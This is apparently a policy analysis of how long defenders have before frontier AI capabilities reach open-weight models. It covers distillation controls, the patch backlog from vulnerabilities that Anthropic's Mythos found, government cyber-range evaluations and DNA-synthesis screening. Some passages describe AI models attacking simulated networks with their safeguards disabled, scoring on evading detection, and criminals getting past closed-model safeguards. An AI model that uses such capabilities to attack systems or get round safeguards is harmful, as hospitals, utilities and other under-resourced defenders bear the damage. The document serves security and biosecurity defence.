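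In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan plausibly argues that blocking distillation should have a visible effect sooner than limiting rented chips. Blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, the later stage that improves particular skills, so it should slow updates to existing models. Limits on rented chips affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

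Longer gaps between releases of strong open-weight models would lengthen the average buffer. Suppose each of these models matches the best closed model of three months earlier. If one comes out every six months, a new capability takes three to nine months to become downloadable, depending on when in the cycle it first appears, with an average of six. If one comes out every 12 months, the range is three to 15 months and the average is nine. Defenders would gain three months on average, but the shortest possible buffer would still be three months.

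This gain would disappear if another developer released a comparable model halfway through the longer interval. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than other Chinese developers on Nvidia chips abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but thinks Chinese developers may become less vulnerable to such restrictions as they learn to use domestic chips. A delay now could therefore make later delays harder to achieve.

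### Would slowing the frontier help?

American companies could also slow their own work, but this would do little to lengthen a buffer that has already begun. Followers could still distill the model if it is on sale, or develop the capability independently if it isn't. A pause might slow them slightly by giving them fewer new ideas to copy, but it could also leave more chips for them to rent.

For the next capability, suppose the leaders would normally demonstrate it in month *L* and an open-weight developer would match it in month *F*. The leaders then pause for *p* months. Let *d* be the share of that delay that passes on to the followers, from 0 if they work independently to 1 if they depend entirely on the leaders. The buffer after the demonstration becomes

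*(F + dp) − (L + p) = (F − L) − (1 − d)p*

If *d* = 0.5, a six-month pause shortens a normal buffer of six months to three. If the followers are fully independent, there is no buffer, because they reach the capability at the same time as the leaders. If they depend entirely on the leaders, the buffer still lasts six months but starts six months later. In this model, a pause can postpone or shorten the next buffer but cannot lengthen it.

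The result is different if the buffer starts with a forecast. Someone who already knew the capability was coming would gain *dp* months, or three in this example, because the pause would delay the capability's spread but not the forecast. A pause is therefore most useful when defenders know what to prepare for and followers depend heavily on the leaders.

80,000 Hours argues that Chinese developers couldn't keep up without American chips and models, which would make *d* fairly large. But a developer six months behind still has plenty to copy, so a short pause would barely slow it at first. The developer would slow more as it approached the leaders and had less left to copy.

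### What delay costs

Leicht agrees with critics of Anthropic that keeping leading models from start-ups harms innovation, because people discover the best uses of a technology by trying it. Defences against distillation affect ordinary customers too. Anthropic says its filter blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, but since 24 September it has charged customers for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones. Some developers have had to rewrite their software to fit the new limits.

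The first partners chosen for Mythos were a small group of American companies. Leicht fears a division between countries that have the best AI and countries that don't, and he expects the American government to use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, such as trade negotiations. A European hospital without access to a closed model may still face attackers using an open-weight equivalent a few months later. The hospital can use the delay to repair known weaknesses, but it can't use the closed model to find new ones.

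Some of this inequality would remain even without security restrictions, because leading models need scarce chips and companies will serve the customers who pay most. Leicht suggests that American allies offer data centres cheap electricity in exchange for guaranteed access. Better defences would also reduce the need for restrictions.

Outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic, which decides whether its models are too dangerous to release, reports who is copying them, and measures how well its own defences work. It also benefits commercially if rivals find copying harder, and its policy proposals for staying ahead of China call American export controls "incredibly successful". These conflicts of interest are a good reason to let an independent auditor examine a sample of the blocked accounts and repeat the tests, though they don't make Anthropic's claims false. Toner also wants the FBI and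 intelligence agencies to investigate how Chinese companies organise distillation, which could provide evidence that doesn't come from those companies' competitors.

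## Whether cyber defenders can use the time

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, which started an adaptation buffer that outsiders can observe. Eight months later, there are public counts of the flaws defenders found and fixed, tests of how well open-weight models can hack, and a few signs of what attackers are doing.

### What Mythos could do

A cyberattack often requires finding a flaw in a program and then writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't. Anthropic claimed that Mythos was a leap in both skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June. It supported the claim about exploits but reached no firm conclusion about finding flaws.

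Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about writing exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos was also the first model to complete both of the simulated network attacks that the UK institute AISI was then using, including one that no other model had completed in any attempt. Several of the comparisons that led some people to think Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

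The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

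Mythos had the most trouble with curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos reported five flaws, and the maintainers accepted one, of low severity. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no sign that Mythos was better than the earlier tools. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier calls it untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details.

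Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Later data cast doubt on the second advantage. Of the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

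April 2026 is therefore a good starting date for a buffer on exploits. Publicly available AI models could already find many flaws before then.

### Who got access

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the project began with twelve major technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. When Anthropic expanded the project, it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for vetted security professionals, creating three levels of access.

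OpenAI gave more people access from the start. Its trusted access programme gives qualifying defenders different levels of access to versions of its models adapted for security work. *The AI cyber race* (2026) dates the wider release of one of these, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to 7 May. A programme like this can reach a small security firm that Anthropic would not have picked as a partner, but it also gives impostors more chances to get through the vetting. Ee and Kraprayoon criticise both companies for having no concrete plan to turn access into protection for the organisations that need it most.

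Governments mostly issued warnings, although some also built tools. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a system announced in July for testing AI models in simulated power systems. In December, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days" and to disconnect old systems they can't monitor or repair. He admitted that none of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

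### How many flaws were fixed

In the first month, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, including 400 serious ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these totals but not how many of the flaws were fixed.

Records are better for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos and other Claude models to scan over 1,000 such projects and publishes the results on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the dashboard's May counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest counts.

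| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 149 reports and released about 23 patches a week. The number of reported but unpatched flaws grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 patches a week, the maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped sending reports. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong or duplicate others, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

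Critics cite a lower number of fixes, taken from Anthropic's detailed ledger. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed there, 15 more than in September, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the figure. But over roughly the same two months, the dashboard's count rose by 208, from 421 to 629. The ledger may be behind, because Anthropic updates it rarely and in bulk. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, is right that Anthropic's two counts don't match, and even by the higher count, most reported flaws remain unpatched.

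### From finding a flaw to installing a patch

A flaw goes through several hands before anyone is safer.

| Step | Who does it | Known speed |
|---|---|---|
| Find a possible flaw | AI model | Almost 12,000 added from early September to 2 November |
| Check that it is real | Outside security firms | 6,376 checked by 2 November, a sixth of the total |
| Write a patch | The software's maintainers | Two weeks on average for a serious flaw, as of May |
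| Publish the details | Anthropic | After 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch |
| Install the patch | Everyone who uses the software | Not measured |

Six security firms reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. They confirmed 94 per cent of the flaws they checked, so the model's false alarms are a smaller problem than the shortage of people at the firms and Anthropic. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, of which only 1,862 had gone on to maintainers, though others had already reported some of the rest.

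Anthropic sent another 3,225 possible flaws straight to maintainers without an outside check. This saves Anthropic time but leaves the checking to the maintainers. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends unchecked findings to projects that sign up. By early November, curl's maintainers had assessed 25 published reports. They rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity. Projects whose code has been checked less thoroughly than curl's will probably get more useful reports.

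The two-week average probably understates the time needed to write a patch. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by then, so the slowest repairs weren't in the average yet. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send fewer reports.

Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that finds flaws and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a model weaker than Mythos. That is about 700 a week, compared with 23 in the open-source projects. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but the companies also had paid staff who could change the code without going through another project's reporting process. So part of the delay comes from a shortage of people with the time and authority to accept repairs, which a better model won't fix.

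Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to vendors, instead of 90. Anthropic's reason is that if one model can find a flaw, another model increasingly can too, so keeping it secret protects users for less time. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, will also move to 30 days in January 2028. The shorter deadline will help if it makes vendors fix flaws faster, but if they can't, attackers will get descriptions of unfixed flaws.

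### Why finding flaws sped up more than fixing them

A company can run thousands of copies of a model to search for flaws, but only a few people know a program well enough to change it safely. A bad patch can also do more damage than the flaw it was meant to fix, so careful organisations test patches before installing them. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped computers around the world and disrupted many airports.

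Suppose an attacker and a defender start looking for the same flaw on the same day. Without AI, each needs 90 days to find it. The attacker then needs 20 days to write an exploit, while the defender needs 20 days to produce a patch and another 60 to get it installed everywhere. The exploit is ready on day 110 and the patch is installed everywhere on day 170, so users are exposed for 60 days.

Now suppose AI finds the flaw in one day and writes the exploit in another, but writing and installing the patch take as long as before. The attacker has a working exploit on day 2 and the patch is installed on day 81, so users are exposed for 79 days even though the defender is twice as fast as before.

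A buffer helps by letting the defender start first. In this example, a head start of 79 days eliminates the exposure, and the four months by which open-weight models usually trail at short hacking tasks would be more than enough. But the head start only helps if someone begins the patch immediately. If the flaw waits in a queue for six months, the four months will be over before repair begins.

### Why hospitals and utilities come last

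Large software companies can get through these steps quickly. In October, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had found serious flaws in several of the world's most heavily tested programs. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that the findings in Google's Chrome browser received 62 official identifiers and that Google had patched them. Google wrote the code, employs the people who fix it and can send the new version to users over the internet.

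A hospital has to wait for other people to fix flaws in its equipment. If a flaw is in an open-source component inside a scanner, volunteers must fix the component, the scanner's manufacturer must add the fix to its software, and the hospital must then find a time to take the scanner out of use. The hospital may have no say in how long the first two steps take. Haigh's advice to disconnect old equipment is reasonable for an unused office server, but a hospital can't always do without an old scanner.

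Ee and Kraprayoon call hospitals, utilities and ports "trailing-edge organizations". These organizations have trouble hiring security staff because banks pay more, and they need experienced people to supervise any AI tool that might interrupt patients' care or the water supply. They have survived with weak security partly because there were few skilled attackers. Cheap AI attacks could remove that protection much faster than these organizations can improve their security.

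Anthropic partly recognises the problem in its new disclosure policy. For software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, it will agree a separate timetable with the vendor. This prevents early publication, but somebody else could still find the flaw. Anthropic's dashboard also counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, so the total of 629 doesn't measure how many hospitals have installed the fixes.

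### Whether the buffer has ended

On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's open-weight model. One of its two tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into exploits. The other, The Last Ones, is AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

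| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws taken to the most severe level | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps in the network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 was far behind at writing exploits, but it completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, only three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos. An attacker can keep trying, so even an unreliable model is dangerous. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be under 1 per cent or over 40 per cent.

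The comparison with American models understates how useful Kimi K3 is to criminals. The institutes tested the American models with their external safeguards switched off, but those safeguards are on in the versions sold to the public. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given initial access.

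The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be good at general work but poor at exploits because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, as American officials allege. Claude's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few exploits. If this is right, restricting a skill in a closed model also makes it harder for rivals to copy. The test results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since Moonshot may have put less effort into teaching the model to hack.

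Open-weight models have improved since July. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 did much better on ExploitBench than Kimi K3, but worse than the best closed models. But Moonshot, which announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, reduced the model's offensive skills before publishing its weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that outsiders couldn't check this until the weights came out in November. Even if the reduction worked, attackers can retrain a downloaded model or use the original Kimi K3.

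Some evidence also suggests that attackers use AI, but it doesn't show that criminals have anything as good as Mythos. On 16 November, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported finding an exposed server with a system called exploit_agent, built to research flaws and turn them into exploits. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that an AI-powered hack took some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. An older model, or a skilled person with AI assistance, might have been enough for either.

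The buffer has ended for some attacks but not for others. Anyone can download a model that finds many kinds of flaw, or one that sometimes breaks into a small, poorly defended network, as many real networks are. The best public tests suggest that open-weight models still couldn't reliably write exploits against well-protected software in the autumn of 2026, though GLM-5.3's score suggests that they soon will.

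### A harder test, and a second buffer

In December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Unlike the earlier simulations, it had strong security controls and no planted route for an attacker. AISI had spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

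The median successful attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. These prices wouldn't discourage many attackers, but the test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake let the models start with more access than intended. AISI also had to disable one of Windows' standard protections.

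Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The model scored 52 per cent on avoiding detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51, so attack skill seems to have grown faster than stealth. A hospital that can't patch everything may therefore still benefit from round-the-clock network monitoring, if it can find an affordable service.

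These results mean a second buffer is running. It began with a forecast in August, when OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach its "Critical" level. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI began releasing the model in September. If open-weight models take six to seven months to match it at long attacks, as they recently have with earlier models, this buffer will end around March or April 2027, or later if this jump proves harder to copy. The same maintainers and security teams now have to prepare for stronger attacks while most of the flaws reported since April remain unpatched.

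### A warning about encryption

A third buffer may have begun on 2 December, this time through a deliberate warning. The US National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others backed the agency's call to upgrade and urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The Times of Israel's *‘Do not underestimate’* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal" but couldn't share the details.

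This resembles the early warning Toner wanted, since everyone can begin work before attackers know the method. But without the details, an organisation can't tell which of its systems are most at risk, and outsiders can't judge whether the urgency is justified. The secret may also be hard to keep if other developers' models can make the same discovery.

Some people confused this warning with four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two post-quantum standards. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, explains that the attack is theoretical and would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of this kind of encryption, so Anthropic's results are no reason to delay the upgrade.

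### Does a newer model beat an older one?

Some people told Toner that whoever has the best AI model can always defend against the rest. In cybersecurity, this would mean fixing every flaw an older model could find before an attacker exploits it.

Experience with curl gives this idea some support. After several AI tools had checked the code, even Mythos found only one minor flaw, so an attacker with an older model would probably have found very little. Judging by Chrome, the method can also work for much larger programs if the company patches quickly. But the newer Claude model still found 62 flaws in Chrome after years of expert testing, so defenders need to keep searching.

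Whether the defender wins depends on repairs as well as on the model. Suppose the attacker's model can find *n* flaws in an organisation's systems. The defender's model has found a share *f* of them, and the organisation has installed patches for a share *p* of those. The attacker can still use

*n*(1 − *fp*)

flaws. With 100 flaws, a model that finds 95 per cent of them and a patching rate of 12 per cent, the attacker has 89 left. With an older model that finds only 80 per cent but a patching rate of 90 per cent, the attacker has 28. The 12 per cent is the share of reported open-source flaws that maintainers had patched by November, and the share installed on users' machines must be lower. At that rate, even a perfect model would leave 88 flaws.

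The argument also depends on a newer model finding everything an older one can. Models search partly at random, so two runs of the same model can turn up different flaws. Some evidence suggests that others are finding the flaws Anthropic hasn't yet dealt with. Between early September and 2 November, the number of duplicates in its ledger rose from two to about 1,650. Garrity had expected this, because the longer a report is left pending, the more likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. Some duplicates may be repeated entries in Anthropic's own records. But if other defenders are finding these flaws, attackers can find them too.

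Finally, the attacker doesn't always have the older model. Criminals may get past a closed model's safeguards, and a foreign intelligence service may have a model nobody knows about. Meanwhile, most hospitals don't have the newest model or the staff to use it. The claim is therefore fairly convincing for Google protecting Chrome but unconvincing for a water company with 20-year-old control software. It would hold for more defenders if they used new models to watch for intruders as well as to find flaws, since they can catch an attacker without fixing every flaw first.

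### How to tell whether the time was well used

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of success, because it rises whenever someone spends more on searching. The number of patches released is better but doesn't show whether they were installed. The most useful figure would be the share of machines running patched software, reported separately for hospitals, water companies and other essential services. It should be published alongside the time from the report of a flaw to the installation of its patch, including the time elapsed so far for patches not yet installed.

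Low numbers of attacks are also ambiguous, because they could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that defenders fixed the flaws in time. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially recorded flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign of exaggeration. Comparing flaws patched early with similar ones left open would help to distinguish the two explanations.

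Researchers could test directly whether defenders used the buffer well by giving the best open-weight model the same budget to attack each of two copies of a hospital's network, one with its April 2026 software and one as it is now. If they had, the model would do much worse against the second. The test should include a security team, since detection may protect old equipment that nobody can patch. Epoch AI's index shows how little researchers measure defence, because only one of its roughly fifteen tests is explicitly about it.

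For each flaw in its ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the flaw's full description. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. This can show that Anthropic had a record of the flaw when it claimed to, but it doesn't show that computers are safer as a result.

The evidence so far is encouraging for a few large software companies and discouraging for most other defenders. Mozilla and Google fixed hundreds of flaws before attackers had an equivalent model to find them. Open-source maintainers doubled the share of reported flaws they had patched, but their backlog tripled. There are no figures on how many hospitals and utilities have installed the patches. That is itself a bad sign, because a government can't decide where to send help before the next buffer ends if it doesn't know which sites are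 still exposed.

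## Whether biological defences can be ready in time

In April 2025 Toner argued, based on a forecast by OpenAI, that the buffer had already begun for AI models that help novices make known pathogens. A new test soon supported the forecast. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on practical laboratory problems in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent. The questions described an experiment that had gone wrong and asked for the most likely cause, which textbooks rarely explain. But a written test can't show whether a model could guide a beginner through the physical work.

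### What developers have declared

In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. Anthropic had already put its Claude Opus 4 model under stricter safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) attributes that decision partly to Anthropic's own trials, in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon notably better with the model's help.

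Anthropic's system cards for its 2026 models use two thresholds. CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones, so Toner's claim is about CB-1. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model hadn't reached CB-2, although it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

A company that can't rule out a danger hasn't shown that the danger exists. The companies' public statements have also been mixed. In April 2026 several biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm.

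### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on what novices can do comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless.

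Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants knew what they had to produce but received no protocol, and they chose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

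Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). AI users succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but chance could explain that difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it.

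The trial was too small to detect a moderate effect, because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

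Participants also had an easier job than a real attacker in some respects. They worked in a laboratory already stocked with equipment and materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of running one project from start to finish. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped fund the work, and each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The Forum represents AI companies, which have an interest in the result, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

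### Why AI helped so little

Zhang and colleagues studied work done entirely on computers and got a very different result. Across eight sets of biology problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. However, only ten people did the written tasks, and some participants already had experience testing language models.

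The difference could mean that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch somebody do the work.

The models also often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. A later analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that incorrect advice was frequent and that missing hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire.

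If manual skill were the only obstacle, better chatbots might do little to shorten the buffer for years. But wrong answers are the kind of fault that developers fix with each new model. The analysis therefore makes the trial less reassuring about the models of 2026 than its main result suggests.

Novices may also learn to use the models better. On the virology test that o3 had passed easily, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own, so the novices would often have done better to copy the model's answer.

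### Whether the buffer has begun

Toner's buffer starts with a clear forecast, and Hong and colleagues' finding of no clear effect a few months later is compatible with that. But if the buffer starts with a public demonstration, it hadn't begun by August 2025. No comparable laboratory trial of newer models seems to have been published, so nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether the buffer has begun since.

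Experts still disagree about how much chatbots add to biological risk. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks their net effect is still relatively limited, according to a Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting on enikos.gr. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, was alarmed that it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that successful biological attacks have been so rare that there is little evidence about which obstacles stop people.

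The trial also gives a rough idea of what people can do with models they download. In April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5, one of the newest models in the trial, on Epoch AI's general index. If general ability is a fair guide to ability in biology, the best open-weight models that spring were about as useful to a novice as the models that had produced no clear benefit in the laboratory. They may have been less useful, since open-weight models have tended to be weaker in science than in mathematics. The trial is unlikely to remain a good guide for long, because the open-weight models of 2027 will probably match closed models that no such trial has tested.

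### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each order with a list of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is.

Governments have been slow to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Scientists showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and companies began developing software for voluntary screening in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In April 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened orders. A year later, a new executive order required agencies to revise or replace those rules (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

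The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded life scientists must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers have to check their customers and screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of a DNA or RNA chain. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

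The policy takes full effect in October 2027, two and a half years after Toner said the buffer had begun. Even then it won't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. Many suppliers may screen all their customers anyway, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to pay for screening.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, collects other criticisms. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but worries that someone could get around it by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that people can modify existing organisms without ordering a whole genome. NIST must also do a lot of work quickly without guaranteed funding.

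Some laboratories have benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA on site. New ones sold under the policy must not run any job that approved software hasn't authorised, but machines already in use are exempt. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that modern cryptography would allow central screening even for machines with no internet connection. This would cover only future machines, so existing ones would remain unscreened until they wear out or are traded in.

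Only Congress can extend the American rules to everyone. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NTI wants Congress to pass one early in 2027 and the Commerce Department to write binding rules within a year. On that schedule the rules would be finished around early 2028, and suppliers would then need time to comply.

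By 2026 the European Commission had included screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, but the European Parliament and member states still had to agree on the text before it could take effect. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

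Full screening coverage is further off. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). Even if the industry meets these goals, an attacker could look for one of the remaining suppliers, so Sentinel Bio also wants policies that keep attackers from knowing which suppliers those are.

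### Masks, monitoring and vaccines

Other defences limit an outbreak after it starts. Their timetables are less clear than the one for screening, so estimates of how long they take are rougher.

Protective equipment is probably the fastest defence to prepare. A good mask filters an airborne virus whether it is natural or engineered, so a government can buy masks before anyone knows what the threat will be. Existing factories could fill a moderate order in months, but they couldn't equip a whole country that quickly. In early 2020 hospitals ran short because buyers everywhere wanted the same goods at once, and a government that waits for an outbreak before buying will face the same shortage.

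Disease monitoring allows every later response to start sooner. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak three weeks earlier means the response begins when there are about one fortieth as many cases. Within months, health agencies can test more samples at hospitals and sewage works that already take part in monitoring. Building a network that can recognise an unfamiliar pathogen probably takes years, because it needs new laboratories, trained staff and an agreed plan for responding to an alarm.

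Vaccines take longer to develop than any other defence, but existing ones can sometimes be deployed the fastest. Toner's claim concerns known pathogens, and governments can already stockpile vaccines against a few of these, such as smallpox. Even with years of earlier research to build on, the first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast. Researchers have worked for decades on a universal flu vaccine, one of Toner's examples, but none has been approved.

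Governments can use a buffer to build factories and plan trials so that they can make a vaccine faster in an outbreak. The length of the buffer limits how much they can prepare. They cannot finish a vaccine against an unknown virus during the buffer, because the final work starts only once an outbreak begins.

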